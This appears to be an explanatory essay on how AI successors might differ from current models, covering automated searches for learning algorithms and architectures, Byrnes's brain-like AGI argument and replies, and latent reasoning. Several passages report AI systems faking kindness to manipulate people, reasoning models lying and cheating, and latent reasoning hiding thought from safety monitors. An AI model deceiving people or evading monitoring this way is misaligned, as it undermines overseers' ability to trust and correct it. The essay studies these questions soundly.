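These chips use a conventional substrate, but their layout is strange. A wireless chip contains metal structures that filter, split and combine radio signals, and engineers normally assemble them from textbook shapes. In the newer approach, a program divides the area into a grid and chooses which tiles to fill with metal until the structure meets its specification. The result looks like a QR code. A grid of 18 × 18 tiles allows 2³²⁴ layouts, or about 3 × 10⁹⁷, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design*, Sengupta says that human designers don't try to comprehend that many possibilities. They add components one at a time, whereas the AI treats the chip as a single object.

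Engineers know that pixelated passives work, but how they work "has received little study", according to Zhou and Sengupta's *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (2026). If a design misses its specification or changes after manufacture, there is no established way to find out why. A standard electromagnetic simulation can still predict the response of any layout. The layouts may also contain familiar parts, since measurements close to the surface of one pixelated filter showed currents resembling those in two textbook components.

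Zhou and Sengupta then tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 could supply the missing explanation. The model received each layout as a grid of text characters, with reference data on simple shapes but no calculator or simulator, and had to describe an ordinary circuit that would behave the same way. It traced the connections correctly in all 22 layouts. Its predicted responses had roughly the right shape, but their features were about 16% too low in frequency for the machine-made designs. It was much worse at identifying a structure's purpose, and it misjudged the intended frequency of all five designs made for 40 GHz. Its predictions were more accurate for random layouts than for optimized ones, which suggests it was analysing circuits rather than recognizing designs.

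The model also tried to repair seven designs that failed their specifications. For each, it could change at most 12 tiles and run five simulations. It improved all seven and brought five within specification. The samples are small, and the parts are fairly simple, with one layer of metal. Still, the results suggest that Sengupta's "cannot" is not a permanent limit, at least for people who have AI help.

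Designers may also be able to choose how strange a layout looks. *K-TRAIL* (2026) cites later work from Sengupta's group on amplifiers whose style the designer can set anywhere "from classical to non-intuitive".

These parts handle radio signals and don't run AI models. If an AI system laid out a processor in the same way, engineers might not be able to explain the layout or repair it by hand. But as long as the processor correctly implemented its instruction set architecture, a model's existing weights would run on it with only the usual rounding differences.

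## A new learning algorithm

Unlike a new substrate, a new learning algorithm changes how a successor gets its weights, so the successor could behave differently on the same chips. There is also better evidence on how strange such an algorithm might look, because researchers have spent years using computers to search for learning algorithms.

### One weight, two rules

Gradient descent uses how steeply L (the objective, or loss) rises with each weight. Backpropagation calculates this by starting at the output and working back through the network, multiplying derivatives as it goes.

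The smallest useful example has two weights in a row. The network multiplies its input x by w₁ to get h, then multiplies h by w₂ to get its output y. Let x = 2, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 3, so that h = 1 and y = 3. If the right answer is 2 and the loss is the squared error, then L = (3 − 2)² = 1. The gradient for w₁ takes three steps:

1. L rises at a rate of 2(y − 2) = 2 per unit of y.
2. y rises by w₂ = 3 per unit of h, so L rises at a rate of 2 × 3 = 6 per unit of h.
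3. h rises by x = 2 per unit of w₁, so L rises at a rate of 6 × 2 = 12 per unit of w₁.

With a step size η of 0.01, gradient descent moves w₁ from 0.5 to 0.5 − 0.01 × 12 = 0.38. The output drops to 2.28 and the loss to about 0.08. In a large network a weight can affect the output along many paths, and backpropagation adds up their contributions. A common refinement called Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and uses them to set the size of the step.

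In 2023 a program found a simpler rule. Chen, Liang and colleagues, mostly at Google, describe it in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*. They wrote a variant of Adam as a short program and let an evolutionary search add, delete and alter lines, scoring each variant on how well it trained small networks. The resulting rule, Lion, keeps only one running average m for each weight w. Given a gradient g, it does the following:

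c = 0.9m + 0.1g
w ← w − η × sign(c)
m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

The sign function gives +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. (The full rule also shrinks every weight slightly at each step.) In the example above, g is 12 and m starts at 0, so c is 1.2 and its sign is +1. With the same step size, Lion moves w₁ from 0.5 to 0.49. It would have made the same move if the gradient had been 0.012. After this step, the average m is 0.12. If the next training example gives a gradient of −0.5, c is 0.108 − 0.05 = 0.058, which is still positive, so Lion lowers the weight again, whereas gradient descent would raise it.

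Chen, Liang and colleagues reported that Lion improved the accuracy of some image classifiers by up to 2 percentage points and did about as well as Adam or better on language models, while using less memory. The search originally produced a messier program than these three lines. The researchers deleted an inverse sine that made no difference to the results and a hyperbolic cosine whose output the program overwrote before using it.

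Although Lion's rule was new, an expert could read and classify it at once, since people had already used both running averages and signs in this way. At first, no one had explained why it worked. Months later, in 2023, *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization*, by Lizhang Chen and colleagues, observed that Lion fitted no existing category of optimizer with a theory behind it. The paper then supplied a theory, showing that Lion lowers the loss while keeping every weight within a limit set by the shrinking term.

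### What automated search has found

Lion's search began from a rule that people already used, whereas the search in *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) began with empty programs. Each program had one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn, and the search could fill these parts with basic mathematical operations on numbers, vectors and matrices. It scored programs on whether they could learn to distinguish two kinds of object in small pictures. The researchers estimated that as few as one in 10¹² possible programs would be good enough for even a trivial task.

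The search nevertheless arrived at linear models, then gradient descent, and then two-layer neural networks trained by backpropagation. It later added other known techniques, such as normalizing the gradient and averaging the weights during training. The best program reached 84.1% accuracy on held-out pairs of objects, compared with 82.2% for a standard two-layer network. The program passes both the classification and explanation tests, although the researchers had to remove redundant code and test the remaining pieces before they could say what each one did.

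Learned optimizers are harder to read, because the rule is a neural network rather than a formula someone wrote. The network takes in a weight's gradient and outputs the change to make, and researchers train it to lower other networks' loss quickly. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2021) trained such networks on three small problems and analysed how their internal states evolved. They found three familiar techniques: momentum (a running average like Lion's), a cap on the effect of very large gradients, and a schedule that changes the step size during training. They also found a new way of adapting the step size to recent gradients. Adam does this with an explicit average of squared gradients, whereas the learned optimizers did it through a shift in their internal state.

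A researcher can therefore classify a learned optimizer by its outer form, and experts could explain these optimizers after studying them. But the problems were tiny. The largest was training a small network to separate two interlocking crescents of points. An optimizer trained on thousands of tasks could contain mechanisms that this kind of analysis would miss.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Before an optimizer can update the system, a rule must determine what it should have done instead, given the rewards that followed its actions. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Nature, 2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a machine to find this rule. Their game-playing agents produced the usual probabilities for each action, along with extra predictions that the researchers gave no set meaning. A second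 network, which served as the rule, took in a stretch of play and produced targets for all these outputs. Gradient descent then moved each agent's outputs towards its targets. To improve the rule, the researchers calculated how changes to the second network's weights would have affected the rewards that agents earned after several updates, and adjusted those weights accordingly.

The discovery process ran on 57 Atari games and produced a learning rule. Agents using this rule averaged 13.86 across the middle half of the results, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human play. That was higher than the scores of the human-designed rules in the comparison. The rule also worked well on games not used to discover it.

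The DeepMind researchers could partly interpret the rule. The extra predictions tended to spike before rewards or before changes in how certain the agent was of its next action, and they contained information about coming events that the standard outputs lacked. The rule also used an agent's later predictions to set targets for its earlier ones, a known idea called bootstrapping, and performance fell when the researchers blocked this. But the researchers described only what the predictions correlate with, without defining them, and offered no short formula that could replace the network. The rule passes classification, since a reinforcement-learning researcher would know what kind of thing it is, but it only partly passes explanation.

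The newest of these searches uses a language model to write the candidates. In *ASI-Evolve*, Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) describe a system that retrieves notes from earlier research, writes a program, tests it and stores an analysis of the result for the next round. They applied it to architectures, training data and learning algorithms. The search for learning algorithms started from GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

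Under GRPO, a model answers the same question several times and a program scores the answers. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the tokens in above-average answers more probable and those in below-average answers less probable, with a limit on how much one update can change these probabilities. GRPO reinforces a right answer more strongly when fewer answers in the group are right. For example, if the model gives eight answers, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and only one is right, its advantage is (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 = 2.65. If four are right, each has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1.

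The researchers gave the system notes from ten papers written after GRPO and let it run for 300 rounds. It tested each candidate on a model with 4 billion parameters, and ten beat GRPO. On a model with 14 billion parameters, three of those ten showed statistically significant gains in every domain tested. The largest improvements were from 67.5% to 80% on one set of competition mathematics problems and from 20% to 31.7% on the 2024 AIME exam.

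One of the winning algorithms replaces the group average with pairwise comparisons. It subtracts every other answer's score from this answer's score, passes each difference through the tanh function, which squashes large values, and averages the results. If it applies tanh to the raw differences, a right answer in the example above gets 0.76 when it is the only one and 0.44 when four are right. Apart from a constant factor, GRPO would give the same numbers if it didn't divide by the standard deviation. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), human researchers had already proposed dropping that division. The algorithm also limits each update differently depending on whether the advantage is positive or negative, and it randomly ignores the gradients of the most influential tokens so that the model does not rely on particular words. A second algorithm keeps the total update within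 a fixed limit by allowing smaller changes to tokens with larger advantages.

A specialist could read either description and classify the algorithm in minutes. The explanations are plausible, but Xu and colleagues don't report tests that remove one part of an algorithm at a time, so it isn't clear which parts produce the gains. The gains may also be smaller than they look. On the AIME's 30 problems, 11.7 points is three and a half problems, and the winning algorithms were selected from hundreds of attempts. The published comparison is with the original GRPO, not the later improvements that the system had read about.

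All of these cases still involve the gradient. AutoML-Zero rediscovered it, Lion and the learned optimizers take it as input, and the two reinforcement-learning searches changed the objective it is computed from. This may be because the searches were narrow. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, a 2026 post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, notes that even ambitious searches over learning algorithms cover a space of about 100 bits, or roughly 10³⁰ possibilities, far less information than a learning system's source code contains. A language model that writes code isn't confined to a space of that size, although the one in ASI-Evolve stayed close to the papers it had read. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, argues that AI can already search more configurations of learning algorithms than researchers could explore by hand. Future searches may therefore find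 methods that differ more from known ones, but the published results show little sign of this yet.

### Byrnes's case for a different kind of learning

Byrnes expects a much larger break than any of these. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never scale to superintelligence, but that brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence) will. By this he means a system that uses the same algorithmic tricks as the human brain, though it doesn't have to copy the brain's wiring or have human drives.

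His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and he thinks it runs a single, nearly uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The instructions for building a brain fit in a fairly small genome, and the same design let people invent farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. So a powerful learning algorithm exists, it is probably fairly simple, and nobody knows how it works. Theories of the cortex disagree, and nobody has used one to build a simulation that can do what the cortex does.

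In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes classifies brain-like AGI as "actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning". Such a system learns a model of how the world works, uses it to consider possible plans, and learns from rewards which plans are worth carrying out. He thinks its closest existing relative is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and Atari games without being told the rules. The main differences from a language model are that brain-like AGI would not get its abilities by imitating human text and would keep learning for as long as it ran.

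He guesses that people could train a system of this kind to human level on something like one consumer gaming chip, using about a thousandth of the computing power that went into language models in 2022. He argues that the performance a developer gets from a given amount of computing depends on the learning algorithm. Older language networks and Transformers already follow different curves, and a more distant algorithm could follow a very different one. He bases the figure on his own estimate of how much computing a brain does, which he defends elsewhere. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²². One commenter on the post put the computing in a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, 15 times as many, which would have cost about $200,000. The cortex proves that an efficient learner is possible, but not how much computing a digital chip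 would need to run one.

Byrnes also expects little warning. He thinks that once the new kind of AI did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research, spread over at most about two calendar years.

The part of Byrnes's case most relevant to alignment is his explanation of why present models seem friendly. Training a language model on text where people write a certain word in a certain context directly makes the model more likely to write that word there. Byrnes calls this a "magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and thinks nothing like it happens in a brain. Kindness in human writing usually isn't a cover for a scheme, so a model that copies the writing mostly copies ordinary kindness.

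A system that learns only from rewards has no such inheritance. In Byrnes's example, someone who sees a man wait in a queue and get ice cream learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but she will join the queue only if she already wants some. Similarly, a brain-like AGI that watched people being kind would learn a fact about people, which it could use to predict or manipulate them. It would become kind only if its reward function, the code that determines what counts as good, made kindness rewarding in itself. Human brains appear to contain something like this, but Byrnes says nobody knows how to write it, and a large part of his research is trying to work that out. Until someone does, he expects such systems to fake kindness whenever that serves their goals.

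### The replies

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, wrote the most detailed reply under the first post. He was not sure that language models would scale to superintelligence either. But he objected that developers would run an inefficient version of any new method on enormous data centres long before anyone could run a good version on a gaming chip, and that they would probably combine it with language models. He gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 high-end chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks, ahead of any larger group.

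Greenblatt also saw no reason for the new method to do without imitation. He argued that people learn partly from other people, and that a brain-like system would probably perform better if its developers also trained it on a huge amount of human data. Byrnes answered that if someone installed a module in Alice's brain that made her repeat whatever Bob said in a similar situation, it would hinder her understanding of him. Greenblatt replied that language models don't learn so crudely, since training on unrelated code improves them at many other things. He added that developers need only find some way to use the data.

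Their disagreement matters for friendliness as well as speed. If developers mix in a large amount of human text, the system might inherit some of the habits that Byrnes credits for language models' good behaviour. Alignment researchers would also have weaker versions to study, possibly for years.

Another commenter argued that evolution works by small steps that must each be useful, so the brain's algorithm should consist of parts that each help on their own. Researchers who found some of these parts would then have a partly working system. Someone else countered that inventors improved the steam engine gradually, but engineers who copy a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes accepted that partial versions would exist, but thought they would attract little notice because they would do nothing language models couldn't already do.

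Other replies questioned whether the cortex is the missing ingredient. One commenter, who had modelled the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, thought that the cortex does roughly the same type of thing as a Transformer. On that view, language models lack some equivalent of the deeper structures, and the next kind of AI would be a language model with additions. Another commenter cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge's view that machine learning has already discovered many of the cortex's secrets. If either of them is right, Byrnes's existence proof is weaker, because the brain's advantage might come from parts that engineers can add to present systems.

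Byrnes still held this view in the discussion under *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), where he says people can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models cannot, "not now and not ever". He states this as an opinion without defending it, and concedes that he struggles to turn it into predictions about what future models will fail to do, which makes it difficult to test. He was more definite in 2025, when he wrote that language models would remain research tools in the same category as programming software. METR's finding that AI use accounts for most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic counts against this, though Byrnes could point out that staff there described the help mainly as assistance to human researchers.

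### Rule, source and continual learning

Byrnes's argument combines three changes that could happen separately. The first is a new rule for setting weights, of which Lion is a small example. The second is a new source of learning, such as trial and error in place of human text. The third is continual learning, in which the system keeps changing after deployment. Each of the first three systems in this table makes only one of these changes to an ordinary language model or game-playing network.

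| System | Rule for setting weights | Source of learning | Still learning in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained with Lion | New | Mostly human text | No |
| AlphaGo Zero, compared with AlphaGo | Gradient descent in both | Self-play in place of human games | No |
| Language model that retrains on each day's work | Gradient descent | Text, rewards or both | Yes |
| Byrnes's brain-like AGI | Unknown | Trial and error | Yes |

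The Go programs show how much the source of training data can matter by itself. DeepMind's original AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and colleagues described in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), started from random play and never saw a human game. They also trained the same network architecture on human games, using gradient descent in both cases. The network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but it was the weaker player.

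In his post on continual learning, Byrnes reserves the term for changes on the scale of a 15-year-old becoming an expert by 35. A language model that looks up a user's favourite colour in a database a year later doesn't qualify. He argues that a model with fixed weights can't achieve change on that scale by imitating learners. A Transformer that watches a game-playing agent improve over a million updates can learn to play as the agent did at various stages, but it can't reproduce what the next million updates would have done, because that would mean running the agent's learning algorithm inside a network whose own weights no longer change. A commenter pointed to Doc-to-LoRA, a 2026 method from Sakana AI that quickly turns new material into a small set of additional weights. Byrnes thought it was clever but not continual learning in his sense, which requires new knowledge to build on earlier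 new knowledge without a fixed limit.

The part of his argument about computing power depends on the new rule. Without a far more efficient algorithm, learning everything by trial and error from a random start would probably take too much computation, and it couldn't be done on the gaming chip. Continual learning supports the narrower point that a test before release can't establish what a system will later learn to do.

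The prediction about friendliness depends almost entirely on what the system learns from. MuZero, the system whose safety profile Byrnes thinks is closest, learns by gradient descent and backpropagation. If people discovered the cortex's learning rule and used it to train a network to predict human text, his reasoning implies that the network would still copy human kindness. It also implies that a network trained by gradient descent without human text would not.

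His worry therefore extends to language models that get more of their ability from rewards. According to Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards became a major new stage of training in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* still compares text prediction to the bulk of a cake and reinforcement learning to the cherry on top, but adds that agent training may take a larger share of the computing. In his second post, Byrnes predicts that this kind of training makes models more competent but somewhat less honest, and cites users' reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors.

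It is hard to measure how far the source has already shifted. Byrnes gives a partly invented example of a model asked for a difficult proof. Its chance of success is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after it has learned from text and 30% after all the reinforcement learning. This gain can be measured in bits, with one bit for each doubling of the chance. Learning from text contributes about 156 bits and everything later about 8, so imitation accounts for 95% of the gain. But a commenter on the 2026 post objected that bits are not equally important, because most of what a model learns from text is facts, such as which pastry a bakery is known for, while a few bits from reinforcement learning might reshape its goals. Byrnes called this a reasonable view of language models and said that he couldn't calculate from first principles how quickly rewards would wear the friendliness away.

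Byrnes notes that people can still mostly read a model's chain of thought, which he takes as evidence that reinforcement learning hasn't yet changed models completely. A teenager could not follow the notes she would write after many years of studying advanced mathematics, so he infers that reinforcement learning has changed models less than those years would change her. Another commenter replied that a readable chain of thought can leave out much of the reasoning behind it, and Byrnes agreed that models could have some new ways of thinking without their text becoming strange.

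If Byrnes is right, the successor he fears would pass the first test of recognition, since he has already named the family of algorithms it belongs to. It might come close to passing the second, because he expects its core to be fairly simple, and a reader who had the algorithm might understand it about as well as she understands gradient descent. But she couldn't infer anything about this system's motives from the friendliness people have observed in language models.

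## A new overall architecture

Gradient descent can train almost any arrangement of operations whose output changes smoothly with its weights. A successor could therefore still be trained by gradient descent and have the "totally different" architecture Aschenbrenner predicted. Language models already propose new architectures, and the largest published experiment of this kind aimed to improve on attention, the step that adds information from earlier tokens to the current one.

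### Attention, and a memory of fixed size

Besides the lists q and k, each token has a third list, v, which holds the information it passes on. The current token's output is a weighted average of these:

output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

Suppose a text has three price notes (tea 7, milk 4, tea 9), each one token long. Let the key k be (1, 0) for tea and (0, 1) for milk, and let v be the price. The third token's query is q = (3, 0), which matches the key for tea. Since d is 2, the three scores are 2.12, 0 and 2.12, and their exponentials are 8.34, 1 and 8.34. The shares of attention are 47%, 6% and 47%, and the output is about 7.8. This mixes the old tea price with the new one, but the model still holds both prices, and a later layer could use their positions to pick out the newer one.

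Linear attention drops the exponential, so token i contributes (q·kᵢ)vᵢ. Because q is the same in every term, the model can add up the products of keys and values as it reads and discard the tokens. In the example, this running total is a memory m of two numbers. After the three notes it is (16, 4), and a query for tea returns 16, the sum of the two prices.

DeltaNet, a kind of linear attention, fixes this by checking what the memory already holds under a key before it writes:

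m ← m + β(v − m·k)k

The network computes β, a number between 0 and 1, for each token. If β is 1, the first two notes change the memory from (0, 0) to (7, 0) and then to (7, 4). At the third note, the memory returns 7 for tea, which is 2 below the new price, so it is updated to (9, 4). Each update is one step of gradient descent on the squared error between the stored price and the new one. A DeltaNet layer therefore runs a small learning algorithm as it processes a text, and what it learns this way is lost when the text ends.

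A memory of two numbers can hold only two prices without interference. If bread costs 5 and has the key (0.6, 0.8), storing it changes the memory to (6.84, 1.12). Looking up bread now returns 5, but looking up tea returns 6.84. Real memories are tables with thousands of entries and have the same problem on a larger scale. A later version, Gated DeltaNet, also lets the whole memory fade, which makes room for new entries.

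In return, the cost grows much more slowly. With lists of 128 numbers, attention needs about 256 multiplications for every earlier token. DeltaNet needs about 49,000 per token, however long the text is. These are totals for one copy of the operation in one layer:

| Length of text | Multiplications, attention | Multiplications, DeltaNet | Numbers stored, attention | Numbers stored, DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
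| 1,000 tokens | 128 million | 49 million | 256,000 | 16,384 |
| 10,000 tokens | 12.8 billion | 490 million | 2.56 million | 16,384 |
| 100,000 tokens | 1.28 trillion | 4.9 billion | 25.6 million | 16,384 |

Many developers now combine the two. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls such hybrids a mainstream design choice and gives the example of Qwen3.5, which has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each layer of full attention.

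### When a change makes a new architecture

Qwen3.5 could be called a new architecture or a variant of the Transformer, depending on how strictly "Transformer" is defined. Anthropic's statement that all current frontier models are Transformers suggests that people in the field use the name loosely. A stricter test would examine the operations, which results can influence which later ones, and what the system carries forward from one step to the next.

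A design that replaces one operation and keeps the rest is a variant of the old design. A new architecture would need to send results along routes that the old design lacks, so that swapping one part back would not restore the old design. An expert would be unable to classify it only if its operations and routes also differed from those of every other known design.

By this test, Qwen3.5 is a variant of the Transformer. A DeltaNet layer takes in and gives out the same kind of lists as an attention layer, so one model can use both. The DeltaNet layer does change the flow of information at one point, because everything from earlier in the text has to pass through a fixed-size memory. A model made only of DeltaNet layers is arguably no longer a Transformer, but an expert would still recognize it because recurrent neural networks handled text this way decades before the Transformer existed.

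### ASI-ARCH

In July 2025 Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, described a system called ASI-ARCH as the first demonstration of "Artificial Superintelligence for AI research". The title refers to a famous move in AlphaGo's 2016 match that surprised human experts. ASI-ARCH started from DeltaNet and looked for better versions of it. Each round went roughly as follows:

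1. The software picked one of the ten best designs so far at random as the parent, along with four designs ranked 11 to 50 as examples.
2. A language model read summaries of their results and relevant ideas from nearly 100 papers on linear attention. It then wrote a rationale for a change and the code to implement it.
3. Another model compared the rationale with the five most similar earlier ones and rejected repeats. Further checks looked for excessive cost and for code that let the network see future tokens.
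4. An agent trained a small network with the new design. If the code crashed, the agent read the error log and repaired it.
5. A third model compared the results with those of the parent and closely related designs, and stored its conclusions for later rounds.

Each design's score gave equal weight to its training loss, its benchmark results and a language model's opinion of its quality.

The search ran 1,773 experiments on networks of about 20 million parameters, each trained on 1 billion tokens. Of these designs, 1,350 beat DeltaNet. The researchers then trained about 400 of them at 340 million parameters. Each stage took about 10,000 GPU hours. The current version of the paper lists 105 successful designs. The first version reported 106, but one of those, SpectralContextMixer, had a higher loss and a lower test score than DeltaNet in the first stage, and the current list omits it.

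Liu and colleagues trained five of the winners on 15 billion tokens and compared them with three human designs. Xu and colleagues also report this search in their ASI-Evolve paper, with results for the same five at 1.3 billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy on the eight tests common to both comparisons.

| Design | 340 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet (human) | 46.54% | 55.76% |
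| Gated DeltaNet (human) | 47.32% | 55.09% |
| Mamba2 (human) | 47.84% | 56.47% |
| PathGateFusionNet | 48.51% | 56.62% |
| ContentSharpRouter | 48.34% | 56.44% |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 48.29% | 57.28% |
| HierGateNet | 48.24% | 56.59% |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | 48.18% | 55.74% |

All five beat every human design at the smaller size. At the larger size, three still did, and AdaMultiPathGateNet scored slightly below DeltaNet. Across all 14 accuracy tests at 1.3 billion parameters, the best of the five scored 0.97 points above DeltaNet, while Mamba2 scored 0.34 points above it.

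These differences are small enough that a single test can account for much of them. More than half of PathGateFusionNet's lead over DeltaNet at 340 million parameters comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which DeltaNet scored 52% and PathGateFusionNet 61%. A program that always answered yes would score about 62%. Gated DeltaNet, which people designed to improve on DeltaNet, is also ahead of it in the first column but behind it in the second.

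The training losses are better evidence that the search found improvements, because loss is less noisy than a score on a few hundred questions. At 340 million parameters, every design on the list has a lower loss than Gated DeltaNet, though sometimes by less than 1%. The gains are probably real at that scale, but some may come from extra computation. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the search's designs may not run as fast as well-engineered human ones.

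The two papers share several authors and report the same 1,773 rounds, so neither is an independent check on the other. They also disagree about how much data the largest models were trained on, which Liu and colleagues give as 15 billion tokens and Xu and colleagues as 100 billion. Liu and colleagues repeated a shorter version of the search twice with a different language model, and the best scores differed by about 3%. That suggests the search procedure is repeatable, but it doesn't test whether other researchers would find that the winning designs perform as well.

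Wang and colleagues argue that comparing architectures at one small size makes it hard to establish whether a gain will last as scale increases. They propose testing each design at five computing budgets, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, before a longer run with a billion parameters. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, each network in ASI-ARCH's first stage took about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, roughly an eighth of the smallest budget.

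Liu and colleagues also claim a "scaling law for scientific discovery", because the number of winners rose linearly with computing time. But a system whose variations had a constant chance of success would produce the same line, so the line does not show that the system was getting better at discovery or that the later designs were more original.

### How new the winning designs are

The five finalists all keep DeltaNet's memory and add other paths beside it. PathGateFusionNet, for example, has one path that copies the token unchanged, two that mix in nearby tokens, one over a shorter range and one over a longer range, and a fourth that uses the DeltaNet memory. A small network, the gate, sets how much each path contributes. It first sets the copy path's share, then divides the rest among the other three.

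FusionGatedFIRNet replaces the ordinary gate with a separate gate for each path. An ordinary gate gives out shares that add up to one, so if one path gets more, another gets less. If two paths both have a score of 2, the ordinary gate gives each a share of 0.5, while the separate gates let 0.88 of each through.

A specialist could classify these designs from a one-paragraph description and would already know most of their parts. Xu and colleagues traced 44.8% of the design ideas in the winners to the system's own earlier experiments and nearly half to human papers it had read, and counted only 6.6% as original. Among all 1,773 designs, the original share was 10.1%, so original ideas did worse than average. In the second half of the search, 78% of the high-performing designs built on ones from before round 900.

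The explanations are less well supported than the classifications. Each design comes with a rationale from the language model that proposed it, and the analysis step inferred what each part contributed by comparing related designs. Removing one part at a time and retraining would be a stronger test.

The setup could hardly have produced an unrecognizable architecture. Liu and colleagues asked the model for "bold changes", but they also told it to keep the layer's inputs, outputs and core dimensions the same. By the test above, this made every candidate a variant. The judge scored designs from 1 to 10, with DeltaNet at 5 and Gated DeltaNet at 10, so a design that departed further than Gated DeltaNet could not score higher for doing so. The software also discarded any design whose loss was more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that the network was seeing future tokens. This was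 a sensible precaution, but it would also have removed a real breakthrough of that size. A design that works well only in large models would probably have failed too, because the candidates were tested at 20 million parameters.

Searches with more freedom have also stayed close to known designs. In *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition*, Koo, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) gave their system, HypoExplore, no starting design. They asked for attention in which tokens influence each other through "fundamentally different connection patterns". After 50 rounds, its best network classified 94.1% of small pictures correctly with 0.9 million parameters, compared with 95.4% and 11.7 million for ResNet-18, a standard human design. That network was a small ResNet with a few learned lists of numbers that collect information from the whole picture and send it back.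 Koo and colleagues relate this idea to two earlier ones, and they also relate the two runners-up to earlier ideas.

*AutoBCI* (2026) reports a similar pattern in networks that read brain signals, where the winning designs combined familiar filters, gates and pooling methods. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), language models proposed designs until the designs stopped improving. On several tasks, a conventional search that recombined parts of those designs then did better than asking the language model for more designs, at the same total cost. Xu and colleagues applied ASI-Evolve to predicting which drugs bind to which proteins, and the architecture it found improved a standard accuracy measure by 6.94 points in the hardest cases, so useful gains from these searches aren't confined to language models.

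This evidence shows that present language models can improve a known architecture on a small budget, and that people can read what they produce. It is much weaker evidence of what a stronger system would do with a larger budget and permission to redesign everything. Such a system might still find that known parts work best, but none of these experiments gave a model the chance to find something better at scale.

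### Reasoning in internal states

Latent reasoning changes much less of the architecture than a new kind of attention might. When an ordinary model writes a chain of thought, it uses the last layer's list of numbers only to choose the next token, and it takes only that token back in as input. The other information in the list is lost, though later tokens can still attend to the results of earlier layers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chosen token carries at most about 17 bits, while a list of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each could hold up to 65,536 bits.

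*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao et al., 2024) describes a method called Coconut. During the reasoning phase, the model takes the last layer's list of numbers directly as its next input, without first turning it into a token. After a set number of these latent steps, it returns to ordinary text and writes the answer. Training starts with examples that include written reasoning, then replaces the written steps with latent ones, a few at a time, starting with the earliest.

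One possible advantage is that the model doesn't have to commit early. If two next steps look promising, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, a model reasoning in writing has to name one, while a list of numbers can represent both until later steps rule one out. Hao and colleagues saw signs of this in a logic test where the model had to find a path through a web of linked statements. Starting from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, they got 97% of answers right with latent reasoning and 77.5% with written reasoning. On grade-school math, written reasoning did better, with 42.9% right compared to 34.1% for latent reasoning.

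A second approach passes each token through the same block of layers many times before the model produces a word. Geiping and colleagues described a model of this kind with 3.5 billion parameters in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). A user can ask for more passes on a hard problem without making the model write more. Later that year, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* reported two more such models, called Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. Their developers trained them on 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times as many as Geiping and colleagues used, and said the models matched ordinary ones of up to 12 billion parameters.

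By the start of 2026, latent reasoning had moved beyond toy problems, but the published models that used it were still far smaller than the leading ones, whose reasoning people can still mostly read, as Byrnes notes. Anthropic's statement about frontier models doesn't rule out a switch to latent reasoning, because Coconut and Ouro are Transformers too. Since the companies disclose so little about their designs, outsiders might first notice the switch when a model's chain of thought became much shorter but its answers stayed as good.

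Coconut is a modest change by the test above. It keeps the same operations and redirects one connection, and an expert could classify the system in a minute. But it removes the readable text of the reasoning, which some safety monitoring relies on. An architecture's distance from the Transformer is therefore a poor guide to how much people lose by the change.

### World models

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start his own company, wants a larger break from current designs. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposes a system that chooses its actions by predicting their consequences. A perception module turns sensor data into a list of numbers representing the current state. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions, a world model predicts the state after each action, and a cost module scores how undesirable the predicted states are. The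 actor adjusts the sequence to lower the scores, carries out the first action, and starts again with new observations.

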